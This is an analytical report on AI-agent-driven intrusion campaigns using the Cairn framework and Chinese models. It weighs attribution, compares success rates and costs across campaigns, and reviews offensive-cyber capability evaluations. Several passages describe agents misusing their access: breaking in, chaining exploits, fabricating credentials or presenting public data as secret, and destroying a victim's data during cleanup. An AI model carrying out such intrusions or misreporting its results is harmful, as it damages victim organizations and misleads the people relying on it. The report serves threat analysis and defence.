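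The tag doesn't name a country either, and Palo Alto Networks has had reasons to avoid naming China. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Unit 42 draft connected another group, TGR-STA-1030, to Beijing. Two people familiar with the matter said the company left China out of the published version because it feared retaliation against itself or its clients. China had recently banned software from about 15 US and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto. In May the company again named no country after attackers exploited a flaw in its firewalls, although the evidence seemed to point to China, according to SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking*.

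If the two sources are right, the company mentioned China in November despite a commercial reason not to, which makes the judgment somewhat more credible. The same reason could have kept the company from making a firmer accusation, so the lack of one is poor evidence that the researchers had nothing firmer. But both sources are unnamed, and the company's policy may have changed during the year.

### Language, models and server

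The operator could have been a Chinese state service, a contractor working for one, a criminal who wanted money, or an imitator who wanted investigators to blame China. Evidence helps distinguish between them only if it would be more likely for some of these operators than for others.

The attackers gave their agents instructions in Chinese. A Chinese state service or its contractor would almost certainly do that, but so would any Chinese-speaking criminal, and criminals do use Cairn. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports at least three threat actors using it, with financial theft among their aims. Someone imitating a Chinese group could also have a language model write fluent Chinese in seconds. But the instructions were presumably in the attackers' own system, so an imitator would have had to expect a leak, or arrange one, for anyone to see them.

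The writing script and clock settings could help narrow down who was behind the campaign, but the news accounts of Unit 42's findings don't mention them. In Amazon's separate case, Greig reports, the operator wrote in Simplified Chinese and the timestamps used China Standard Time. Mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones.

The use of Chinese models is weaker evidence, because anyone can download GLM or DeepSeek. In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM 5.2 to contain a cyberattack by autonomous OpenAI models (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*). The Cairn attackers and an American defender picked the same model within a few weeks of each other. Treating the language and the models as independent evidence would also count some of it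 twice, because someone who works in Chinese is more likely to know and choose a Chinese model.

The server in Hong Kong adds very little evidence about who was behind the campaign, since people can rent servers there from almost anywhere. A state service that wanted to hide its origin might avoid Hong Kong, and an imitator would find it convenient. EconoTimes's list of the signs that Unit 42 pointed to includes the Chinese instructions, the models and the choice of targets, but not the server. This fits the low grade that Unit 42 gives IP addresses by default.

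Cairn is public, and Snorre found both apparent attackers and apparently legitimate testers using it. The pack of exploitation skills in the attackers' copy is more distinctive. In its attribution method, Unit 42 treats common tools as weak evidence and rare ones as much stronger evidence, so finding the same pack on a known group's server could be stronger evidence than the language, the models and the Hong Kong address combined. Nobody appears to have published such a match.

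### The choice of targets

The operators typed in their targets, so the list reflects what they wanted. In some other campaigns, attackers scan the whole internet for one flaw and end up with whichever organizations have it.

The list of victims doesn't fit a financial motive well. Chip companies can pay ransoms, but human rights groups and defence-policy bodies rarely have much worth stealing except information. Nobody has reported that the attackers demanded a ransom or sold any data, although the absence of such reports after two or three months doesn't prove much. The teachers' union fits espionage less well, because a million member records would be useful to a fraudster, though intelligence services also collect personal data in bulk.

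The list is less helpful for deciding which country was interested, because many governments want to know more about chips and American defence policy. The four human rights and civil society groups could be much more revealing, depending on what they do. The Chinese government would be the obvious suspect if they work on Tibet or the Uyghurs, but not if they work on prisons in Latin America. Unit 42 presumably knows, but the public doesn't know who the groups are, so outsiders have to take the most important clue to the country partly on trust.

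The security company Proofpoint had more evidence in another case, when it attributed a series of email attacks on AI experts to a Chinese group it calls TA419. Proofpoint based this on the group's malware and internet infrastructure, as well as on targets that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). The news accounts of the Cairn campaign mention no malware or infrastructure that matches a known group, so the evidence for who was behind it is mostly the choice of targets.

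The choice of targets can't show whether a state service or its contractor ran the campaign, because a contractor attacks whoever interests its client. A contractor is a serious possibility here. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory by ten agencies from seven countries, says a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, enabled government-linked hackers who attacked organizations around the world. *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), links three companies to another campaign and describes a commercial ecosystem with ties to Chinese intelligence.

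Contractors may attack civil society too. *Tall Tales*, by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, examines phishing by attackers who impersonated people their targets knew. Citizen Lab thinks these attackers probably did nothing except break into email accounts, which might mean that they had a contract for that one job and that others did the surveillance and harassment.

### An illustrative calculation

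Bayes' rule can combine the signs. Each explanation starts with a share of belief. One multiplies that share by a likelihood ratio for each sign, which measures how much more likely the sign would be under that explanation than under a chosen baseline. One then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The table compares each possible operator with a criminal. A 20 under "Targets" means the operator would be 20 times as likely as a criminal to choose targets like these. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

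| Operator | Starting share | Language and models | Server | Targets | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state service | 10% | 2 | 1 | 20 | 400 | 42% |
| Contractor for one | 10% | 2 | 1 | 20 | 400 | 42% |
| Criminal | 79% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 79 | 8% |
| Imitator | 1% | 2 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 8% |

The starting shares are based on the assumption that most people who break into systems with a tool like Cairn want money, and that few pose as Chinese spies. The factor of 2 for language and models comes from assuming that about half of the criminals who want money, and nearly all the other operators, would work in Chinese with Chinese models.

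With these numbers, the combined probability that the state service or the contractor was behind the campaign rises from 20% to 83%. It reaches only 33% without the evidence from the targets, but still reaches 77% without the evidence from the language and models. The result also depends on how unusual the targets are. Replacing each ratio of 20 with 5 gives a combined probability of 67%.

The probability that an imitator was behind the campaign rises from 1% to 8%, because a good imitator would produce every sign that points to China. More signs of the same kind wouldn't help rule out an imitator, and this explanation remains unlikely only because its starting probability was so low. TrendAI, another security company with a published attribution method, tells its analysts to expect false flags and shared infrastructure.

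The state service and the contractor have identical ratios, so the calculation can't be used to distinguish between them. If every such contractor acted on government orders, the chance that the government directed the campaign would be 83%. If they all chose their own targets and looked for a buyer afterwards, the chance would be 42%. It is therefore consistent to think that the campaign was probably Chinese intelligence collection and to be quite unsure that the government ordered it, which is roughly Unit 42's position.

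The table also leaves out some possible operators, such as a hobbyist or another country's spies who weren't trying to look Chinese. Adding them would lower all four final shares a little, or by more if the civil society groups turned out to have no connection to China.

### One operator or a small team

The news accounts don't give Unit 42's full reasoning for its estimate of how many attackers there were. Unit 42 probably based the estimate on the fact that the operations ran on the same customized copy of Cairn and often needed little human input.

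The shared copy is weaker evidence of a small team than it seems. A small team would use one server, but twenty people in an office could also share one. If Unit 42 found the operations by getting into that server, it would have found only those run from there, even if the same organization had many other servers.

One person could have handled the workload. Even if all 25 operations started within two weeks, that is fewer than two a day, and many of them consisted of a domain name and a one-line goal. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days, or about four a day. IT Brew describes Unit 42's earlier case as a campaign by one Chinese-speaking actor with two aliases. These cases show that a campaign like this doesn't need a large team, but they don't rule one out. With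 agents doing the work, 19 overlapping intrusion attempts are compatible with almost any number of people, though they would once have been good evidence of a large team.

The estimate also covers only the people running Cairn. Somebody had already collected the VPN addresses and shared passwords for the semiconductor supplier, and somebody presumably meant to read whatever the agents retrieved. The same person could have done all three jobs, or different departments could have, in which case a single Cairn operator would be one employee in a much larger organization.

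The server may hold better evidence. Separate login accounts would suggest several users, though one person can have two accounts and a team can share one. The times at which new goals appeared might fit one person's working day, or they might run around the clock, which would require shifts. Unit 42's framework also treats repeated typing errors and developers' nicknames left in files as useful traces. None of the news accounts mentions such evidence, so outsiders can't judge how firm the estimate is.

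### Responses and outside assessments

The Chinese government, Zhipu and DeepSeek do not appear to have responded publicly to Unit 42's findings. When Proofpoint accused the TA419 group, the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately answer a request for comment. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

Zhipu and DeepSeek might be able to help establish who was behind the campaign. If the attackers rented access to the models directly from the companies, the companies may have records of their accounts, payments and requests. The news accounts don't report how the attackers got access.

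No outside analyst seems to have publicly confirmed or disputed the attribution. Jones writes of a "suspected" China-nexus group, which fairly reflects the attribution's moderate confidence but isn't a separate assessment. Amazon's case doesn't confirm the attribution either, because it concerns other attacks.

Some commentators expect attribution to become harder in general. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* describes an espionage group that used AI to expand its malware and had seven families of remote access tools, five of them previously undocumented. Analysts often connect attacks by finding the same unusual code in each, which works less well if an attacker can easily produce new code for every operation.

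Attackers who use a public framework leave less code of their own to compare. But Cairn stores the operator's goals in plain language, which malware rarely does. A goal of obtaining documents on a particular weapons programme would be better evidence of espionage than most code, while a goal of obtaining bank details would suggest a financial motive instead. Publishing even a few of the 25 goals, with the victims' names removed, would let outsiders test the claim about motive and rely less on the list of targets.

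## Other attacks run with AI agents, compared with this one

Four other companies also reported attackers using Cairn. Two smaller security companies, Gambit Security and NorForge, described cases in September and October 2026, and Google and Amazon published theirs within eight days of Unit 42's report. Along with three campaigns that used other tools, these cases help to show whether CL-STA-1238 was unusual in how often it succeeded or in what its agents could do.

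### Online retailers

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an attacker who wanted money. Gambit recovered the attacker's staging server, a machine for storing tools and stolen data, and found that the attacker had used three open-source programs. Strix searched for vulnerabilities, Cairn tried to turn them into full break-ins, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent, served as the operator's console.

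Between 10 and 15 September the operator started 105 projects in Cairn, which uses "project" for what Unit 42 counts as an operation. The agents compromised at least 27 companies in those six days, to varying degrees. The campaign had begun in July and was still running when Gambit published its findings on 22 September. By then the attacker had taken the details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two companies and planted card-stealing scripts on five companies' websites.

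Gambit had three kinds of evidence: some of the stolen data, which was on the server; some of the card-stealing scripts, which were visible on the victims' public websites; and logs and the agents' own claims. Sela accepted many of those claims because a substantial part of them had checked out against the first two kinds of evidence. That is a sensible way to use an agent's records, but it may slightly overestimate their accuracy. A claim to have read an internal database is harder to confirm than a script on a public website, and the agents could have been less accurate about the things nobody could check.

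Someone had deleted 57 of the 105 projects before Gambit could analyse them, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. Sela doesn't explain the deletions. The remaining projects could overstate the operator's success if the deleted ones were failures, or understate it if they contained evidence of successful thefts.

The server also held a count of the operator's prompts, which is missing for CL-STA-1238. The operator typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions, or about seven and a half per session. Most were short instructions to start an attack, take a general next step or do something with access that the agents had already gained. So the human effort per target was small, but it included deciding what to do after a break-in, when most of the harm is done.

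Some of the harm in the attack Gambit reported may have been accidental. In at least one case the agents' cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data, which probably didn't help a thief who wanted to stay unnoticed. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the ballot document at the standards body was overwritten by accident. However, the attacker in Gambit's case had given the agents cleanup instructions, and there is no sign that the attackers in Unit 42's case did.

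### The price of an attempt

The attacker Gambit described rented models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many of them. The account showed $7,005.71 in spending over the four weeks to 25 August. Because the attacker then continued for three weeks at about twice the daily volume, Sela estimates the full bill at $12,000 to $18,000. The attacker had also calculated that 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each, with a range of $3.13 to $79.31 per target.

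The $25 is the price of attacking a company, whether or not the attack works. If each of the 105 projects cost the mean amount, the total would be $2,673, or about $99 for each of the 27 companies that the agents compromised. These figures exclude the servers and the operator's time. They may also exclude some of the model use, since "scan" could refer only to the search by Strix and not to Cairn's work.

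Nobody has published the cost of CL-STA-1238. At Gambit's mean price, its 25 operations would have cost about $640. They may well have cost more, because some ran for over two days. Even several times that amount would be trivial for an intelligence service and affordable for one person, so the cost doesn't indicate which of the two was responsible.

### Open control panels

Gambit's findings led NorForge to look for more Cairn panels. Snorre used Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines, and kept finding new panels that anyone could open. Of the more than 20 that seemed malicious, 14 probably belonged to one Chinese-language cluster, which NorForge calls AIA0001. Those 14 panels held over 1,100 projects. Most of the targets were in the United States, Japan and Australia. The attackers seemed to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems so they could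 make money from it later.

AIA0001 was more automated than CL-STA-1238 in how it chose victims. Its tasks appear to have come from a pipeline that fed websites to Cairn, including shops where software had already checked that a customer could place an order. The people behind it must still have decided what kind of website they wanted, but nobody needed to pick each victim, whereas the attackers in CL-STA-1238 picked each one themselves.

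The day after NorForge published its findings, Arghire reported that over 100 organizations had been hacked with Cairn. This figure is presumably based on those findings, but it covers at least three groups of attackers, so it isn't clear how many of the organizations AIA0001 hacked.

Gambit and NorForge may also have observed some of the same attackers. Both describe Chinese speakers who used Cairn against online shops at around the same time. If Gambit's attacker is part of AIA0001, adding up the two sets of victims would count some companies twice.

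### Aerospace companies and universities

Greig reports that on 17 November Google researchers described the use of Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies. This account is the least detailed, and does not say how many companies were involved, when the intrusions happened or how Google found out. It is mainly evidence that Cairn attacks reached another sensitive industry.

Amazon's evidence on the university attacks came from the attacker's open Cairn panel. The victims were not Amazon cloud customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), so Amazon presumably had no logs from them to compare. The operator supplied a list of addresses at East Asian universities outside mainland China and asked for a way to run commands on their machines. The attacks began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours, though that duration may partly reflect when Amazon looked, since it found the panel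 on 10 September.

Most of the agents' work was unsuccessful. Besides the 16-hour attempt on one university's database, they spent over six hours on another university's systems. They gathered about 80 real usernames from sources such as staff directories and research papers and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations, but none worked.

The agents then came to a server running MONAI Label, an open-source program that researchers use to label medical scans. The program had a path traversal flaw, which lets someone uploading a file make the server save it outside the upload folder. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the agents were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they first mapped the program. They gained complete control of the machine later, in a separate session in which they used the same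 flaw again, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

The operator stepped in once, to give the agents a connection into a second university's network, where the same program was running. Greig reports this as a second breach using the same flaw, but The Hacker News says Amazon believes this and hasn't confirmed it. The inference is reasonable, but the operator could have got in another way.

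Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day, because it could find no earlier fix, warning or mention of it. This is the best-supported finding in any of the Cairn cases, because outsiders can check it without trusting anything an agent wrote. The program's maintainers confirmed the flaw and corrected the source code on 19 October, but by 21 November they had not released the corrected version. On 23 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. The claim that the agents found the flaw without a hint from the operator still depends on the panel.

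### Campaigns with other tools

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It reports that the attackers had roughly thirty targets and succeeded in "a small number of cases". Anthropic could watch the attack because the agents ran on its own model, Claude, but it could not see anything the attackers did with other models. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, so attackers and investigators both have to check its reports.

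The exposed file server case, which Unit 42 published in July 2026, contrasts with the Cairn campaign. The attacker ran DeepSeek's model in Hermes and tried to exploit more than 460 targets, some with agents and some by hand. The agents' attempts all failed. Working by hand, the attacker is confirmed to have obtained data from three organizations and the ability to run commands on 11 other systems. In one agent attempt, the model started from a list of 25,209 exposed systems in China, sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three with a vulnerable version of the software. It got into none of the three because the pages it needed required a login.

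The third campaign was much larger. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports findings by the security company CrowdStrike on a Chinese state-sponsored group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. From 17 October, the group used Artex, another open-source penetration-testing framework, against more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American semiconductor and defence organizations. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. A human operator directed the agents at important points.

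In one of these intrusions, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost $140 at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, or $1,400 at a dollar per million. Gambit's $25 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a long intrusion into a well-defended organization.

### Success rates side by side

The table divides the reported successes by the reported attempts wherever both numbers exist. Google's case has neither.

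| Campaign | Attempts | Successes | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-STA-1238, Cairn (Unit 42) | At least 19 organizations | 10, with access or data taken | At most 53% |
| Online retailers, Cairn and others (Sela) | 105 projects | At least 27 companies, to varying degrees | At least 26% |
| Open panels, Cairn (Snorre, Arghire) | Over 1,100 projects in one cluster | Over 100 organizations, perhaps in several clusters | About 9% |
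| Universities, Cairn (The Hacker News) | Number not published | One confirmed, one inferred | Unknown |
| Claude campaign of 2025 (Anthropic) | Roughly 30 organizations | "A small number" | Unknown |
| Hermes and DeepSeek (Unit 42) | Over 460 targets | 3 organizations and 11 systems, all by hand | About 3%, and 0% for agents alone |
| Artex (The Hacker News) | Over 200 organizations | 9, with confirmed activity inside | Under 5% |

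The numbers for Cairn, Artex and Hermes measure different things, so they aren't evidence that Cairn works ten times as well as the other two.

The figures for these attacks count different units. Several projects can concern one company, as apparently happened when the attackers Unit 42 described returned to difficult targets with another model. Counting projects then gives a lower rate than counting companies would. The 11 systems in the Hermes case could belong to 11 organizations or to two.

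The companies also used different definitions of success. CrowdStrike counted nine organizations where the attackers were active after getting in. Unit 42's broader category includes the leak of user records from the defence-policy programme, which might not have met CrowdStrike's standard. CrowdStrike also published less than two weeks after the Artex attacks began, when some may still have been under way.

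The choice of targets also differed. The people behind CL-STA-1238 picked organizations one at a time and, in at least one case, already had shared passwords. The Hermes agent targeted whatever an internet search engine listed. An attacker who starts with a password should succeed more often than one who starts with 25,209 unfamiliar targets, whatever software they use.

Missing records could change the rates a great deal. If all 27 compromised companies in Gambit's case belonged to the 48 projects that survived, the rate among those projects was 56%, almost the same as Unit 42's. If the deleted projects all failed, the rate for the whole six days was 26%, half of Unit 42's.

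The figure of 10 out of 19 comes from a small sample. If the 19 organizations were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 73%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in roughly 95% of samples.) The operators chose their targets, so the interval is only illustrative, but it shows that chance alone could account for a large difference between two campaigns of this size.

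Timing may explain some of the contrast between Unit 42's two cases. In the summer Andy Piazza told IT Brew that most AI attacks were "not very successful", and the agents in the Hermes case had failed. The only recorded session in that case dates from 7 May, before Zhipu launched GLM 5.2, the most-used model in CL-STA-1238. Better models could have made the difference, but so could better targets, and two cases with different attackers aren't enough to separate these explanations.

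### Careless attackers and hidden ones

Much of this evidence exists because attackers left a panel or server exposed. Those who secure their machines are much less likely to appear in such reports, so the known cases over-represent careless attackers.

Snorre saw no obvious state activity on the open panels and assumed that state hackers know how to protect a dashboard with a password. Amazon's case suggests that this is only partly right, since an attacker with a suspected connection to China left a dashboard without one. But Amazon did not establish that a government was involved, so Snorre's assumption may still hold for professional state hackers.

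The bias could affect the numbers in either direction. Careless attackers may be less skilled, in which case the known cases understate what a skilled operator can do with agents. But an attacker with 14 panels is more likely to leave one open than an attacker with a single panel, so the busiest attackers are also easier to find. Someone who runs one Cairn server against three targets may be much more typical than AIA0001 and may never appear in a report.

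Other kinds of evidence miss different attacks. Moses writes that Amazon's network of decoy machines captured requests from Artex agents between 3 October and 5 November, including working notes from their campaigns. Decoys can catch a careful attacker, but only if the attacker's agents contact them. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* draws on its work helping a company after a ransomware attack. The attacker said during negotiations that AI agents had done the work. Such cases come almost entirely from successful attacks, because a company that never notices a failed attack is unlikely to call in investigators.

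### Whether the operators could be the same

No company appears to have published a link between CL-STA-1238 and any of the other campaigns. If one group ran several of these campaigns, there would be fewer independent cases than it seems, and CL-STA-1238 would include more than 25 operations.

The attacker Amazon described is the closest match in time and method. Both campaigns used Cairn in September and had instructions in Chinese, and Amazon and Unit 42 each suspected, with moderate confidence, a connection with China. But thousands of people could fit most of that description, since Cairn was free and popular by then. The targets don't overlap in any obvious way. The attacker in Amazon's case left the Cairn panel open, whereas the copy in Unit 42's case had a login page. This difference is only weak evidence against a common operator, because one operator could have added the login later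 or run two servers with different settings.

Google and Unit 42 may also have investigated some of the same intrusions. The aerospace companies in Google's case might fall under either "defence" or "advanced manufacturing" in Unit 42's list for CL-STA-1238, but the public accounts contain too little about either set of victims to tell.

Vapor Panda's targets are the closest match to those of CL-STA-1238 and include American semiconductor companies, defence organizations and think tanks. Its Artex campaign began shortly after the known Cairn operations ended, which could equally mean that one group changed tools or that two groups had the same customer. CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda since 2021 and knows its malware, but nobody has reported that malware in the Cairn campaign.

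Gambit's attacker and AIA0001 are less likely to be behind this campaign because they targeted payment systems. There is some overlap in the models, but it is weak. Gambit's attacker ran Strix on GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and Cairn on V4.1 Flash, whereas this campaign used V4 Flash. Unit 42 investigated both this campaign and the Hermes case, so it would have been well placed to notice if the same attacker was behind them.

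A better test would compare the pack of exploitation skills from Unit 42's case with the 78 attack skills that Gambit found in its attacker's copy of Hermes.

### Volume and complexity

In Unit 42's view, AI increased the number and range of attacks in the Cairn campaign without making them more complex. The increase in volume fits the other cases well. Gambit's attacker started 105 projects in six days, and CrowdStrike concluded that Artex let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled manually. Nobody has compared the same attackers with and without agents, but one person probably could not have run Gambit's campaign by hand.

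Amazon's zero-day looks like a counterexample to the point about complexity. Using an unknown flaw has traditionally been a sign that an attacker was skilled enough to find it or rich enough to buy it, but here the agents found one within minutes.

However, the flaw was simple. Path traversal is an old kind of mistake that human testers routinely look for. MONAI Label requires no login unless its owner turns that feature on, and its latest release dates from 2024. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) lists what the agents tried during the 16 hours on the database. They used more advanced techniques there, including attempts to corrupt the database's memory and to escape from the restricted area in which it runs scripts, and these failed. The agents got in where the weakness was simple, as one would expect if Unit 42's view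 is right.

The case against that view is stronger if complexity also means the number of steps an attacker has to link together. The MONAI Label flaw only let the agents write files, so they had to work out how to use that to take control of the machine. One of Gambit's projects linked about ten steps, from a flaw in a login form to control of one server and then of another that hosted the company's blog. Each step was familiar, but a person would need patience and some skill to connect them. Unit 42's ransomware case involved more than 50 known techniques, and Unit 42 thought human operators would normally have needed about two weeks to have the same effect.

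Other criminals had obtained a zero-day with help from AI before the attackers in the Amazon case did. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reported in May that they had planned to use it against many targets at once, and The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says that Google stopped the attack before it began. Their exploit was ready before the planned attack, whereas the agents in the Amazon case found their flaw during an attack, while looking for any way in.

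*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a later Unit 42 report, describes attackers who used agents with standard tools, and it shows no obvious change in the company's view. The description fits the Cairn campaign, where none of the published breaches involved a known zero-day in a widely used product. Unit 42's claim about complexity seems fair for those breaches, at least if "complexity" refers to the kind of flaw.

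AI agents can find more zero-days than a person of equal skill by testing more programs. If one in 200 little-known programs has a simple flaw that nobody has noticed, a person who tests ten programs a month would find one about every 20 months, while agents that test 100 a week would find one about every two weeks.

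## What controlled tests show about the tool and the models

Nobody outside the victim organizations knows how hard the targets in the field cases were to break into. In a controlled test, the designers usually know the system's weaknesses and can check whether an agent exploited them. No published test appears to have run Cairn on GLM 5.2 or DeepSeek V4, the models it used in Unit 42's records. The evidence comes instead from a contest that Cairn entered with a different model, tests of the Chinese models in other frameworks, and comparisons of similar agents with human professionals.

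### Cairn in Tencent's contest

oritera's *Cairn* counts 610 teams and 1,345 participants in the April 2026 contest, Tencent Cloud's second for AI penetration testing. The first had drawn 238 teams, according to Xi'Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025), and required them to build agents that worked without human help. In the second, Cairn finished third even though it alone solved all 54 problems, so the ranking must have depended on something else as well, perhaps speed.

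The complete system ran for the first time at four in the morning on the day of the contest, with no tuning and no specialized security tools, so oritera is unlikely to have fitted Cairn to the contest's problems. Cairn can't have used GLM 5.2 in the contest, because Zhipu released that model two months later. The attackers therefore had a newer model as well as their pack of exploitation skills.

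Even a perfect contest score is a poor predictor of success against live networks. Contest organizers plant the flaws, so every problem has a solution and an agent that keeps trying tends to find it. A real organization may have no flaw that an outsider can reach. If half of all organizations had no such flaw, an agent that solved every solvable problem would still get into only half of them.

Contests of this type also normally confirm a solution automatically. The agent submits a flag, a hidden piece of text that it should be able to get only by breaking in. On a live network, the agent has to judge for itself whether it has succeeded. Its failed attempts there can also lock an employee's account or alert a security team, which are not risks in a contest.

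### How far the models get

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM 5.2 and V4 Pro in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight were for people with at least ten years in the field. GLM 5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

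The models did less well on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. GLM 5.2 reached step 11 on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

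CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds two benchmarks. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult hacking puzzles. ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an exploit a model can build from each.

The security lab Irregular tested GLM 5.2 on single tasks and on multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model did strong technical work on the single tasks but completed none of the scenarios. The model often finished an early stage but then failed to build on that progress in later stages.

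| Test | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CAISI) | 39% | About 32% | 71% for GPT-5.5, 66% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Building exploits (CAISI) | 21% | No result | 41% for GPT-5.5, 57% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| The Last Ones (UK AISI and CAISI, AISI) | Step 11 of 32 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Step 28.5 for the strongest |
| Multi-stage scenarios (Irregular) | None solved | No result | Better for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

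The 32% for V4 Pro is an estimate from a subset of the puzzles. In its evaluation of that model, CAISI put it about eight months behind the best American models across all subjects. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An attacker using the public versions would get less help, so the practical gap may be smaller than the one in the table.

GLM 5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. This makes it more plausible that no model refused the work in the campaign.

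The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained access to a network of 20 machines, while the breaches that Unit 42 described were mostly about getting in. A model that gets a third of the way through the test could therefore still have broken into real organizations often. The breaches seem to have needed few steps, such as guessing a password and then creating accounts, and the tests make it believable that GLM 5.2 and V4 Pro could carry them out. It would be much harder to believe that either model had taken over a large company's whole network alone, and no account of the campaign reports that.

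None of these tests covers V4 Flash, presumably a weaker model than Pro, so the results support its eight operations less well.

Trying a second model can help even if it isn't better than the first. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 on ten penetration-testing scenarios. V4 Pro was weaker, but it approached the scenarios differently, so together the models were more capable than GLM 5.1 alone. Attackers with access to both model families could benefit in the same way, though Flash and Pro may be too similar for switching between them to add much variety.

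### Agents against professionals

The most realistic comparison with people took place on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten professionals and gave each up to ten hours of active work. They also ran several existing agents and two versions of their own framework, ARTEMIS, on the same networks. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other combined models from several companies.

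The table counts every report the participants submitted. Several professionals often found the same flaw, so their 69 valid reports cover 49 different vulnerabilities.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | False | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 2 (18%) | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 5 (45%) | $18 |
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 (3%) | About $60 each |

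The version of ARTEMIS that came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, cost almost as much per hour as a person. A cheaper version, at $18 an hour, beat only five of the ten.

Over the ten hours the researchers scored, each valid report cost about $66 from the better version, $30 from the cheaper one and $87 from the professionals. These figures leave out the time it takes to sort real flaws from false reports.

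The framework made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex and none in a third framework, CyAgent. On a benchmark of separate puzzles, however, GPT-5 did not do clearly better in ARTEMIS than in CyAgent. A framework that keeps track of a long search seems to matter more on a large network than on a small problem. AISI's tests may therefore understate what GLM 5.2 can do in Cairn, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the models.

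Codex stopped in less than 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept going for 16 hours. Cairn can use Codex for its workers, so Cairn's ability to keep going for two days probably comes more from its own loop than from the agent program inside it.

Lin and colleagues also chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints about them. It then found all four. Its main difficulty was recognizing what to look for, and a human operator with earlier research can help most with that.

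*AI Agents vs Humans*, a smaller study by the cloud security company Wiz with Irregular, tested agents on ten lab websites modelled on real security failures. It reports that the agents solved nine, most for under $1 per success and all for under $10. An experienced human had solved all ten beforehand. When the researchers gave the agents a whole domain to search instead of one site at a time, the agents found fewer flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

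Wiz also tried an agent on a real incident. The agent took about 500 actions in an hour, stayed close to the few locations the researchers had given it, and found nothing. A human investigator found an exposed management page with a default password in about five minutes. The comparison was uneven because the investigator had watched the agent fail and knew what not to try.

### Familiar flaws, repeated attempts and low prices

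Wiz's labs contained several of the weaknesses on Unit 42's list, including login bypasses and websites that show records to the wrong user. Agents handled these well in the labs, so they may plausibly have done so in the campaign too.

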